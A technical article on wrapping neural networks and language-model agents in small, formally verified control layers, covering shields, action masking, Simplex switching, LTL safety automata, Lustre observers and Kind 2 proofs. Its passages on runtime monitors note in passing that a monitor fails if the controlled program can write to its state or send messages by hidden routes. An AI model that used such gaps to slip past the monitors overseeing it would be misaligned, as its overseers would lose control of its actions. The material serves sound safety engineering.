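# Bounding learned components with verifiable synchronous and finite-state control layers

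## What a control layer around a learned component is

A control layer is a small program that limits what a machine-learned component can cause. The learned component may be a neural network that steers a vehicle or a language model that issues commands to other software, and its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Engineers write the control layer by hand or generate it from a formal statement of the rule it should enforce, and they keep it small enough for a computer to examine every state it can enter. If they succeed, the whole system obeys the rule whatever the learned component outputs. Researchers in control theory, embedded programming and computer security developed these methods between about 1980 and 2000 for systems that involved no learning.

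### Why engineers check the layer and not the network

A neural network turns numbers into numbers through layers of weighted sums, using weights learned in training. It has far too many possible inputs to try them all. For example, a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels per pixel can take 256¹⁰²⁴ different values, a number with 2,467 digits. By contrast, a finite-state machine with 300 states and ten yes-or-no inputs has 300 × 2¹⁰ = 307,200 combinations of state and input, which a laptop can go through in less than a second.

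A verifier can check whether any point in a whole region of inputs leads to a forbidden output, without trying the inputs one at a time. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied this problem for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved it NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons, so every known algorithm needs exponential time on the hardest cases.

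A network that controls something is harder to verify, because its output in one step changes its input in the next. Bournez and colleagues modelled such a loop as the repeated application of one network, xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ), and asked whether it ever enters a forbidden region. If the number of steps is limited and the limit is written in unary, with one mark per step, the problem stays NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, where twenty digits can represent about a million steps, the problem becomes NEXP-complete, which provably rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. With no limit it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it for every network. These results concern worst cases and exact arithmetic, and existing verifiers do settle some questions about some networks. But a builder has little reason to count on them when the network is large and has to run for hours.

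It is also often unclear what to check. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) observes that proving an image classifier correct would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who had this definition would hardly need the network. He shows how little one can learn from a network's weights by comparing two small networks, each with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The first has only weights of 0, 1 or −1, and a short calculation shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These outputs are close to the larger input, but one cannot tell from the weights how far off other outputs might be.

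Many safety rules avoid both difficulties because they concern only what the system does and a few facts about its surroundings. For example, the rule "the motor is off whenever something stands in front of the cart" requires no theory of what the network has learned.

### Reactive systems and ticks

A reactive system, such as a flight controller, responds to its surroundings for as long as it runs, whereas a compiler delivers a result and stops. Ngo (2016), in *Reactive and Synchronous Reactive Programming*, credits the term to Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*. Pnueli (1990) concluded that a specification of such a system must concern the sequences of states or events it generates, since there is no end result to judge.

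Synchronous programs divide time into ticks. In each tick, the program reads all its inputs, computes, and emits all its outputs. As formulated in *Towards Coq-verified Esterel Semantics and Compiling* (Berry and Rieg, 2019), the synchronous hypothesis is that this reaction takes no time: the inputs do not change during the tick, and the outputs appear in the same instant.

Synchronous programs are deterministic, so the same sequence of inputs always produces the same sequence of outputs. When two ordinary threads run concurrently, the scheduler may run either one first, and the result can depend on the order. Concurrent parts of a synchronous program read the same frozen inputs and the same value of every signal they share, so the scheduler cannot affect the result.

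Real processors take time, but the hypothesis is a fair simplification as long as every reaction ends before the next tick begins. A builder who chooses a tick of 50 milliseconds therefore has to prove that the code's worst-case execution time, the upper bound on how long it can take on the chosen hardware, is no longer than that. The network also needs a deadline. If its answer is late, the layer has to treat the tick as one without a proposal and emit a default.

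### A layer small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network drives a warehouse cart. The control layer around it uses three propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current tick: *obstacle* (a sensor reports something within two metres ahead), *request* (the network outputs a request to move) and *drive* (the layer powers the motor). The layer must keep the motor off in any tick with an obstacle and in the tick after it.

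The layer needs one bit of memory, hence two states, *free* and *recent*. It starts in *free*.

- In *free*, an obstacle switches the motor off and moves the machine to *recent*. Without an obstacle the motor follows the network's request and the machine stays in *free*.
- In *recent*, the motor is off whatever the network requests. The machine stays in *recent* if there is an obstacle and returns to *free* if there is none.

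This is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on the current state and the current input. It consists of a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, an input alphabet, an output alphabet, a transition function δ and an output function λ. In tick t, with state qₜ and input iₜ, it emits λ(qₜ, iₜ) and moves to qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, iₜ). Because δ and λ are functions, the machine is deterministic even if the network is not, since the network's request is just another input to the machine.

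A layer that edits inputs or outputs within the tick in this way is called an enforcer. Each tick on which it changes or replaces the network's output counts as an intervention.

### Stating the rule and proving it

The cart's rule is a safety property. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety property as a rule for which every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into compliance. Its examples are that the level in a water tank never falls below one litre and that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds.

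A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the cart reaches the loading bay". No finite run violates it, since the cart may always arrive later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, such as "the cart reaches the bay within 600 ticks". If the cart has not arrived by tick 600, the run shows a permanent violation at tick 601.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such rules. It adds operators about time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→). Three of these time operators are enough to express most of the rules that control layers enforce.

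- **Always**, written G. G(obstacle → ¬drive) holds if, in every tick, an obstacle means that the motor is off.
- **Next**, written X. G(obstacle → X ¬drive) holds if every tick with an obstacle has a tick with the motor off directly after it.
- **Until**, written U. (¬drive) U start holds if the motor stays off in every tick before *start* first becomes true, and *start* does become true at some point.

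The whole rule for the cart is G(obstacle → (¬drive ∧ X ¬drive)). The last clause in the definition of "until", which is easy to overlook, requires that *start* eventually occurs. This is a liveness condition, so a designer who only wants to forbid early motion uses a weaker "until" that omits it.

Software can translate any safety property in LTL into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads its inputs at each tick and enters a violation state when the property fails. The cart's automaton has the states *free*, *recent* and *violation*, and it reads only *obstacle* and *drive*. If the motor runs while an obstacle is present or while the automaton is in *recent*, the automaton enters *violation* and stays there.

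Model checking then determines whether the layer keeps the rule. The model checker runs the layer and the safety automaton together from their initial states. It tries every input in each pair of states it reaches and records each new pair, until it finds no more. The cart has four input combinations per tick. From (*free*, *free*), each leads either back to the same pair or to (*recent*, *recent*), and the same two pairs are the only ones reachable from (*recent*, *recent*). The search ends after eight transitions without finding a violation, which proves that the layer keeps the rule in runs of any length. Because the search tries both values of *request* in each pair, the proof covers every network that could be attached.

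If the programmer had forgotten the state *recent*, the motor would have followed the request whenever the way was clear. The model checker would then have returned a two-tick counterexample, with an obstacle on the first tick and a clear way and a request on the second.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts the two settings by noting that in a state-based program, whether a bad state is reachable depends on the length of a path. Searching for such paths takes little computation. According to Bollig, checking whether a Büchi automaton, the standard machine for infinite runs, accepts any run takes time linear in the number of states and transitions. But the number of states multiplies when machines run together. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, give the example of ten machines with five states each, whose combination has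 5¹⁰, or about ten million, states. "Small" in the definition of a control layer therefore refers to the size of the combined machine, not the length of the code.

The proof also assumes that the propositions are correct. The code that computes *obstacle* from sensor readings is called the labelling function. If it misses a pallet, the layer lets the cart drive into the pallet, even though the rule is still formally satisfied.

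### Where the layer can sit

The cart's layer sits after the network and edits its output, which is the simplest placement. Its ability to prevent collisions depends heavily on the rule it enforces. Suppose the cart travels at 3 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It then needs 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop, but the sensor reports obstacles only at two metres. The cart therefore hits the obstacle even though the layer cuts the motor on time in every tick.

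Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal is visible. According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), most older enforcement methods look only at the run so far and step in once it is about to break the rule, which can be too late for a learning system in the physical world. An enforcer that looks ahead needs an environment model, a formal description of how the world may respond to the system's actions. Software can use this model to compute a shield, an enforcer that also avoids actions that would make a later violation unavoidable.

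A layer placed before the network gives it a list of allowed actions in each tick, and the network picks from the list. Machine-learning researchers call this action masking. It avoids the need to overrule the network's choice, but it works only with actions that the layer can enumerate and judge in advance. The layer must issue the list before the network chooses, yet the layer's next state depends on that choice. Alshiekh and colleagues handle this by letting the output function λ read only part of the input, while the transition function δ reads all of it. The builder has to enforce the list in code, because a network that only receives the list as input can still pick an action outside it, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

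A control layer placed beside the network acts as a switch. The network controls the system until the system comes close to leaving the recoverable set, the states from which a simpler backup controller is proven to keep it safe. The backup controller then takes over. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. The switch only has to check that the backup controller could still keep the system safe after the network's action, not that the action was a good one.

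The layer can also be a state machine that surrounds the network and calls it only in chosen states. Scade, the commercial tool for the synchronous language Lustre, has a construct for this called an *activation condition*, which Benveniste, Caspi and colleagues describe in *The Synchronous Languages 12 Years Later*. A part of the program runs only in ticks where its condition is true. In other ticks, its outputs keep their last value, or a default if it has never run. A designer has to allow for these frozen values, since the rest of the program can still read an old steering command until something replaces it. Workflows for software agents, in which a language model fills in some steps of a fixed procedure, have the same form.

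| Placement | What the layer does in a tick | What it guarantees | What its designer must know about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the network | Passes the output on or replaces it | The outputs keep the rule, provided that some allowed output exists in every reachable state | For a rule about outputs alone, only how to compute the propositions; for a rule about consequences, an environment model |
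| Before the network | Restricts the actions open to the network | The same, provided that the network cannot act outside the list | The same, plus a finite list of actions and the effect of each |
| Beside the network | Leaves control with the network or gives it to the backup controller | The system stays in the recoverable set | Dynamics good enough to prove the backup controller and compute that set, and a reliable measurement of the current state |
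| Around the network | Calls the network or leaves it idle | Steps happen only in the permitted order, and the network has no effect in states that do not call it | The stages of the task and the events that separate them |

The placement in the last row gives the weakest guarantee about any single output. In states that call the network, the state machine accepts any output unless another layer checks it, so builders combine placements. If each of two layers can only forbid actions, the combined system obeys both layers' rules, but together they may forbid every available action. The cart then stands still, which is safe in a warehouse but may be unsafe on a level crossing.

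### Origins

Control theorists developed this idea first. From the early 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham studied systems, such as machines in a factory or packets in a network, that move from state to state through events. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. The supervisor never forces an event. It can restrict the system to a desired set of event sequences exactly when no uncontrollable event leads out of that set. If one does, there is still a unique largest subset that the supervisor can achieve, and so a least restrictive supervisor.

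Their example is a maze of five rooms with a cat, a mouse and one-way doors, one of which cannot be closed. The combined system has 25 states. The least restrictive supervisor that keeps the animals apart and always leaves them a way back to their starting rooms needs only two states. Wonham and colleagues recall an early reviewer who declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the main paper was accepted only by the third journal.

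The synchronous languages came from France in the same decade. Esterel dates from 1983. Berry and Rieg recount that most computer scientists at the time assumed concurrent programs run asynchronously. Reactive controllers needed concurrency and determinism, and Esterel provided both by dropping asynchrony. Lustre and Signal followed, for continuous control and signal processing.

All three languages had to deal with a flaw in the synchronous idea. If two machines react instantly to each other, their combination may have no consistent reaction, or several. A program that emits a signal exactly when that signal is absent is the smallest case. Benveniste and colleagues set out three answers:

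- Lustre forbids instantaneous loops outright.
- Esterel accepts a loop if the compiler can prove that it always has exactly one solution.
- Signal treats a program as a set of constraints that may have any number of solutions, and checks for a unique one before it generates code.

Industry took the languages up for aircraft, trains and nuclear plants.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor limited to watching a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. He introduced security automata to describe these properties. One such automaton has two states and forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor cannot enforce "a customer who has paid receives the service", because stopping the program does not deliver the service.

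Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. For example, a monitor cannot enforce a maximum wait in seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing, but it can enforce a maximum wait counted in execution steps. Schneider also noted that the method assumes the monitor can observe every relevant step and halt the program, and that the program cannot write to the monitor's state. Observing every relevant step can be hard because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and a rule against sending holds only if the monitor recognises each of them as a send.

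## Writing the safety rule as an automaton

Builders usually receive a safety rule as a sentence, such as "after a brake request the throttle stays off for the next 3 ticks", though they can also mine rules from driving data. To turn the sentence into a safety automaton, the builder chooses the propositions, writes the labelling function that computes them, states the rule in temporal logic and compiles the formula. Finally, the builder tests the automaton on traces, which are recorded or invented sequences of ticks. Every later proof takes the automaton as given, so a mistake at this stage can leave the system unsafe even though the proofs are valid.

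### Propositions and the labelling function

The brake rule needs two propositions: *brake* (a request to brake arrived in this tick) and *throttle* (the command sent to the engine in this tick is above zero). A short list is better because each added proposition doubles the number of input combinations per tick and is another value the labelling function can get wrong.

The labelling function has to define details that the sentence doesn't specify. A brake pedal's position reading may be noisy at rest, so the function might set *brake* to true only above 5 per cent of full travel. If a tick lasts 100 milliseconds, a 40-millisecond tap on the pedal can fall between two readings, so the function has to record any request since the last tick. It also needs a value for ticks in which the sensor sends nothing. The safe default for *brake* is true, because a false alarm only cuts the throttle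 for 300 milliseconds, while a missed request lets the engine push against the brakes. For a proposition that permits something, such as "the path is clear", the safe default is false.

### The brake rule as a formula and an automaton

In LTL the rule is

G(brake → (X ¬throttle ∧ XX ¬throttle ∧ XXX ¬throttle)).

This formula allows the throttle to be on in the same tick as the request, because the sentence covers only the "next" ticks. Adding ¬throttle inside the inner brackets would require the throttle to be off in that tick too.

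One way to compile the formula is to work out, after each tick, what the rest of the run must satisfy. At the start, this is the whole rule, R. A tick without a request leaves R unchanged, while a tick with a request leaves R ∧ ¬throttle ∧ X ¬throttle ∧ XX ¬throttle. If the throttle then stays off and no new request arrives, the remainder shrinks to R ∧ ¬throttle ∧ X ¬throttle, then to R ∧ ¬throttle, and then to R. If the throttle comes on while ¬throttle is due, the remainder is "false", which no continuation can satisfy. Further rewriting produces no new formulas, so the automaton has five states, one for each number of ticks remaining from 0 to 3 and one for violation.

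| Ticks remaining | Throttle off, no request | Throttle off, request | Throttle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 with a request, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | violation |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | violation |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | violation |
| violation | violation | violation | violation |

A limit of n ticks needs n + 2 states. If the tick shrinks from 100 to 10 milliseconds, a 300-millisecond limit grows from 3 ticks to 30, and its automaton grows from 5 states to 32. One automaton of that size is still small, but ten independent rules of this kind have up to 32¹⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combined states, compared with 5¹⁰ (about 10⁷) at the longer tick. A model checker can list 10⁷ states one by one, but 10¹⁵ is too many.

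The short tick does make the reaction faster. A request that arrives just after a reading waits almost a full tick, and the rule then allows the throttle for one more tick. After the driver touches the pedal, the engine can therefore keep pulling for up to 200 milliseconds with the long tick and up to 20 milliseconds with the short one. A sensible builder picks the longest tick whose delay the vehicle can tolerate.

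### Testing on traces

A useful test set contains traces that should pass and traces that should fail, most of them close to the boundary between the two. Each trace below exposes a different mistake.

| Trace | Expected result | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No request, throttle on in every tick | pass | "and" in place of "implies", which demands a brake request in every tick |
| Request in tick 1, throttle on in tick 2 | fail | A formula with only XXX ¬throttle, which covers the third tick alone |
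| Request in tick 1, throttle on in tick 4 | fail | A count that ends one tick early |
| Request in tick 1, throttle on in tick 5 | pass | A count that ends one tick late |
| Requests in ticks 1 and 3, throttle on in tick 5 | fail | A count that a new request does not restart |

A rule this small can also be tested exhaustively. The builder writes a second checker with a different design, for example one that stores whether each of the last three ticks had a request. This checker has 2³ = 8 memory states plus a violation state. If a five-state and a nine-state machine differ, they differ on some trace of at most 5 + 9 − 2 = 12 ticks, and there are only 4¹², or about 17 million, traces of that length. If the same person wrote both checkers, both may contain the same misreading of the sentence. The hand-labelled traces guard against that.

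LTL describes infinite runs, but test traces are finite. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines safety for the plans of software agents in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. In LTLf, X ¬throttle requires a next tick, so a recording that ends with a brake request breaks the rule even if the throttle never came on. A test program should instead use the "weak next" operator, which is true in the last tick.

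### How a rule goes wrong

A system can satisfy the brake rule because *brake* is never true. This can happen if the labelling function reads the wrong field of a message. Every test run then passes, and the only symptom is that the automaton never leaves state 0. Engineers call such a pass vacuous. To detect it, they count how often the test runs visit each state, or use the model checker to test whether the system satisfies G ¬brake. If it does, the proof of the brake rule doesn't show that the system behaves correctly when *brake* is true.

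Missing brackets can make a rule almost vacuous. By the usual convention, G applies only to what directly follows it, so "G brake → X ¬throttle" means (G brake) → X ¬throttle. Any run in which at least one tick has no brake request satisfies this formula. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) built *nl2spec*, a tool that uses a language model to translate sentences into LTL. One example they give the model translates "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" as "G a -> c U b", which has the same fault under the usual convention.

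A missing environment assumption usually shows up as an unrealistic counterexample. Suppose a second rule requires the vehicle to clear a level crossing within 100 ticks of entering it. Without an assumption about how drivers brake, a model checker will find a run with a brake request in every third tick, in which the throttle never comes on and the vehicle stands on the rails. The builder can then add the assumption that at least ten ticks separate two requests, and prove "if the assumption holds, the rule holds". (Such assumptions also help determine whether a layer can enforce a rule at all.) However, this implication is also true when the assumption fails, so the proof does not guarantee the rule if a driver pumps the pedal. Since the assumption is itself a safety property, the builder can compile it into a second automaton that raises an alarm when the assumption fails.

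Contradictory rules can be hard to spot because they often conflict only in rare situations. Suppose a rule, G(rear → X throttle), requires the throttle to come on in the tick after a warning of a collision from behind. If a warning arrives in the same tick as a brake request, or in either of the next two ticks, this rule requires the throttle and the brake rule forbids it. Checking whether any run satisfies both rules does not reveal the conflict, because a run with no requests and no warnings satisfies both. Software finds such conflicts by running both automata together and looking for a reachable state in which every possible output leads to a violation. Someone then has to decide which rule takes priority.

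Contradictory assumptions are worse because they make every proof succeed. The model checker should therefore also check whether "false" follows from the assumptions alone. If it does, the assumptions contradict each other.

The remaining mistake is to compile a liveness rule into a safety automaton. Cosler and colleagues give a typical specification for two processes that share a resource: G(r₀ → F g₀) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁), where F means "eventually". Each request r must eventually lead to a grant g, and the two grants must never coincide. Only the last part is a safety property. No finite trace violates the first two, so a safety automaton compiled from them has no reachable violation state and accepts every trace. A tester who tries to write a finite trace that should fail will find that none exists.

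The operators in a formula do not determine this, though. Another formula in their data, (F b) → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)), contains both F and U, but it only requires *a* to happen before the first *b*. A trace in which *b* comes first violates it, so three states are enough. Dantas and colleagues mention a rule of this form for software agents, which requires authentication before access to data.

The usual substitute for liveness is a deadline, like the cart's 600 ticks. The automaton for "after a brake request the vehicle stops within 40 ticks" needs 42 states: one for no pending request, one for each number of ticks left from 40 to 1, and one for a violation. Unlike in the throttle rule, a second request must not restart the count, or a driver who kept pressing the pedal would postpone the deadline forever.

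The 40-tick deadline depends on an assumption about the road. A vehicle at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 4 seconds, which is 40 ticks of 100 milliseconds. On ice, where it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 ticks.

### Translating sentences with language models

Few people who know what a vehicle or a software agent must not do can also write LTL, so researchers have tried to automate the translation. The most cited measurement is for a related task, translating descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for planning software. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 145,918 descriptions, each paired with a correct file, from three simple domains, such as stacking blocks. It tests a generated file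 against the correct one by filling in whatever each goal implies but leaves unstated, turning both files into graphs and checking whether some renaming of the objects makes the graphs equal.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, without examples or extra training, produced syntactically valid files in 96.1 per cent of cases and solvable ones in 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. The best fine-tuned model, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, reached 34.2 per cent. Some of the errors were shallow. For example, the models often declared types for objects in domains that have no types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this. But the gap between valid and correct files still matters, because a planner will solve a valid file even if it describes the wrong problem.

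These figures are now out of date, although Dantas and colleagues still relied on them in 2026 when they called specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems. On the first attempt and without examples, GPT-5.5 produced a file equivalent to the reference in 93.2 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in 96.7 per cent. The sample is small and differs from the 2024 test set, so the new figures cannot be compared directly with the old ones. The sample was not easy, however, since the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored only 18.3 per cent.

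Rules with time limits may still be harder. Rosa and colleagues also tested problems in PDDL 2.1, which adds durations and numeric quantities. Their automatic checks accepted 93 to 100 per cent of the two stronger models' final files, but only 7 to 25 per cent had the same structure as the reference. A file can differ in structure and still describe the right problem, so the true error rate, which nobody has measured, lies somewhere between the rates implied by the two tests.

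Their results are also evidence against letting a second language model approve the translation. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the files and criticised them. When the researchers checked 24 outputs by hand, the critic's verdict matched theirs on 13. It had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. In one group of problems, repairs based on such feedback reduced the share of files that matched the reference from 66.7 to 56.7 per cent.

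Reported accuracy in translating natural language into temporal logic depends heavily on which part of the task a benchmark measures. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) trained its translator on "lifted" sentences, with placeholders for the specific propositions, so that it learns only the logical structure. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that existing systems handle this structure with high accuracy but struggle with grounding, or connecting the placeholders to facts in a particular system. A builder can remove most of that difficulty by defining the propositions and the labelling function first and restricting the translator to those propositions.

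### Ambiguity and clarifying questions

A better model cannot remove ambiguity from a sentence. Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate, and at least 9 of the 36 they received were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where *b* holds now or in the next step. The tool returned G(a → XX b), which requires *b* only in the second step. Someone else might take the sentence to require *b* in both of the following steps, as the brake rule does with "for the next 3 ticks".

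Their tool addresses this by showing which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the sentence. The user corrects a part, and the model translates the whole sentence again. With OpenAI's Codex, a model from 2022, the first translation was correct for 16 of the 36 sentences. After at most three rounds of corrections, 31 were correct. The five failures included "Once a happened, b won't happen again", which has the same form as Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file. Since the users were correcting towards a known answer, the study provides little evidence about people who are unsure what they want.

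*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) translates English sentences into signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities and real time, and asks the user to clarify vague or ambiguous ones. In STL, G[l,u] φ holds at time t if φ holds at every moment from t + l to t + u, and F[l,u] φ holds at t if φ holds at some moment in that interval. The system first looks for vagueness, such as a missing number, time or condition, and asks the user for the missing information. It then looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, it generates several candidate formulas from the same sentence, translates them back into English, compares the results and asks the user about the difference.

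On two benchmarks, the final formulas agreed with the reference on 82.7 and 84.9 per cent of sampled traces, against 70.3 and 73.6 per cent for the best earlier system. A wrong formula can agree with the right one on most traces, so these figures don't show how many formulas were correct. The people who answered the questions also had at least three years of experience with STL. When Fang and colleagues replaced their trained detectors with a general prompt to each of five commercial models, asking questions improved agreement for all five models on one benchmark and reduced it for all five on the other, so poorly aimed questions can apparently do harm.

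The system gets even its showcase example wrong. After two questions, the requirement is that if x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, x₂ "will decrease 0.5" for 30 seconds from the first time this happens. The resulting formula is F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5). By the definitions above, its 30-second window starts at time 0. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula constrains x₂ from 0 to 30 seconds instead of from 100 to 130. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5 rather than to decrease by 0.5.

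Other translators try to reduce such errors by breaking up the sentence. Hierarchical decomposition splits it into a tree of clauses, translates the smallest ones and assembles the formula from the bottom up. For the brake rule, the top of the tree is "always, if A then B", where A is *brake* and B splits further into "for the next 3 ticks" and "the throttle is off". Dantas and colleagues list a 2025 translator of this type. Cosler and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that good fragments help. When they gave Bloom fragments produced by Codex, a stronger model, Bloom correctly translated 4 of 11 sentences it had previously got wrong.

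According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), some translators treat translation as classification, picking one of a fixed set of rule patterns and filling in the blanks. This suits control layers well because an engineer can compile and test the automaton for a pattern such as "after P, no Q for n ticks" once and then reuse it. However, a rule that fits no pattern still needs an expert.

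A person has to confirm the formula, however it was produced, and that person may not read LTL. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes short explanations that link each part of the formula to the sentence, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. But if the model that wrote the formula also writes the explanation, it can repeat its misreading. For safety rules in LTL, software can instead compile two candidate formulas into automata, run them together and return the shortest trace on which they disagree. The user then only has to say whether the vehicle may behave that way. For G(brake → XXX ¬throttle) and the full brake rule, the trace is a brake request in tick 1 and an open throttle in tick 2.

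## Programming the layer in a synchronous language and proving it

The brake rule's automaton can detect violations but not prevent them. Preventing them requires a layer between the network and the engine, and a proof that the engine command always obeys the rule. As with the cart, the proof treats the network's output as a free input, which may take any value of its type in any tick. Because the proof assumes nothing else about the network, it still holds if the network is retrained, fails, or is deliberately trained to break the rule.

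### The layer and its observer

A program in Lustre consists of equations between streams, which are sequences with one value per tick. The expression `pre x` is the value of x in the previous tick, and `a -> b` is a in the first tick and b in all later ones. The order of the equations has no effect. The following node, as Lustre calls a component, holds the throttle off for three ticks after a brake request:

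```
node layer (brake, request: bool) returns (throttle: bool);
var hold, next_hold: int;
let
  hold = 0 -> pre next_hold;
  next_hold = if brake then 3
              else if hold > 0 then hold - 1
              else 0;
  throttle = request and (hold = 0);
tel
```

The network supplies `request`, and `hold` is the number of ticks, including the current one, for which the throttle must stay off. A brake request in tick 1 makes `hold` equal to 3, 2 and 1 in ticks 2, 3 and 4. In tick 5 it is 0 again and the engine follows the network.

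The rule itself goes into a synchronous observer, a node that reads the other streams and reports in each tick whether the rule holds. Like the second checker in the exhaustive test, this observer stores the last three brake inputs, so it cannot repeat a counting mistake in the layer:

```
node observer (brake, throttle: bool) returns (ok: bool);
var b1, b2, b3: bool;
let
  b1 = false -> pre brake;
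  b2 = false -> pre b1;
  b3 = false -> pre b2;
  ok = not (throttle and (b1 or b2 or b3));
tel

node top (brake, request: bool) returns (ok: bool);
let
  ok = observer(brake, layer(brake, request));
  check ok;
tel
```

Given the line `check ok`, the model checker tries to prove that `ok` is true in every tick. Kind 2 (2026), an open-source model checker for Lustre, lets the top node's inputs take any values, so the proof covers every network and every sequence of brake requests. Champion, Mebsout and colleagues (2016) point out in *The KIND 2 Model Checker* that observers can express any safety property that a finite automaton can recognise. The observer only reads, so it cannot change what the layer does, and the builder can leave it out of the finished product.

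Kind 2 also lets the builder keep the network in the model as an "imported" node, which has inputs and outputs but no program text. Its outputs are then unconstrained, and the proof is just as general. The proof becomes less general if the builder declares the network as an imported function instead, because an imported function always returns the same output for the same inputs. This excludes networks with memory, random sampling or weights that change during operation. The proof also becomes less general if the builder adds a guarantee to the node, for example that the network never requests throttle while the driver brakes. The model checker uses this guarantee in the proof but has no program text to check it against, so retraining the network may invalidate the proof.

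A free input of type `real` ranges over the mathematical real numbers, but a faulty network can also output the floating-point value "not a number" (NaN), for which every less-than and greater-than comparison is false. Suppose a layer limits a steering angle with "if it exceeds 30, use 30; if it is below −30, use −30; otherwise pass it on". The model checker will prove that the angle stays within the limits, yet the compiled layer will pass NaN to the steering motor. The code that passes the network's output to the layer should therefore replace NaN with a default.

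A layer that sets `throttle` to false in every tick would also pass the check. The builder can rule this out with `check reachable throttle`, which has Kind 2 search for a run in which the throttle comes on. To catch vacuous rules, the builder can write the rule as `check not throttle provided (b1 or b2 or b3)`, so that Kind 2 also tests whether the condition after `provided` can ever be true.

### The proof by enumeration and by k-induction

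At the start of a tick, the layer stores one of four counts and the observer stores one of 2³ = 8 brake histories, so there are 32 combined states. A search from the initial state reaches only eight of them, because the history determines the count. For example, the count is 3 whenever the last tick had a request. The search checks all four combinations of `brake` and `request` in each of the eight states, finds `ok` true every time and stops.

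If each tick lasts 10 milliseconds, the limit is 30 ticks, and this observer would have 2³⁰ histories, or about a billion. The builder could rewrite it as a counter with 31 states or use a method that does not list states.

Kind 2 translates the program into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula over numbers and truth values. Its main method is k-induction, which proves a property P in two parts:

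- **Base case.** P holds in the first k ticks of every run.
- **Step case.** If P holds in k consecutive ticks, starting from any contents of memory, it also holds in the next tick.

For the brake rule, k = 2 is too small. The solver can start from a memory in which `b1` is true and `hold` is 0. The network requests nothing for two ticks, so the observer reports no violation. In the third tick the network requests throttle while `hold` is still 0, and the brake request, now stored in `b3`, makes `ok` false. This starting memory never occurs in a real run, because a brake request always sets `hold` to 3, but the step case does not exclude it.

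With k = 3 the step case succeeds. The solver now has to compute the first three ticks with the program's equations, so in the fourth tick `b1`, `b2` and `b3` contain the brake inputs of those three ticks. A request in the first tick sets `hold` to 3 in the second, so `hold` is at least 2 in the third and at least 1 in the fourth. A request in the second or third tick leaves `hold` higher in the fourth, so the throttle is off in each case.

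Increasing k does not always rule out impossible starting memory. For example, `hold` never equals 7, because the count never exceeds 3. But for any k, the solver can start with `hold` at 7 + k and let it count down without brake requests, so that the property holds for k ticks and then fails. The remedy is to prove a stronger property, such as "`hold` is at most 3", which passes with k = 1 and implies the original. Kind 2 searches for such helper facts, known as invariants, while k-induction is running. It also runs a method called IC3, which strengthens the property step by step until induction succeeds. Champion and colleagues found that k-induction and IC3 each prove some properties that the other cannot.

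### Loops and large compositions

In the layer, `hold` and `next_hold` depend on each other, which is harmless because `pre` puts a tick between them. If the programmer forgot `pre` and wrote `hold = next_hold`, the two values would depend on each other within one tick. The equations would still have exactly one solution, but it would hold the throttle off only in the tick of the request. Lustre forbids such loops, so its tools reject the program in a step called causality checking.

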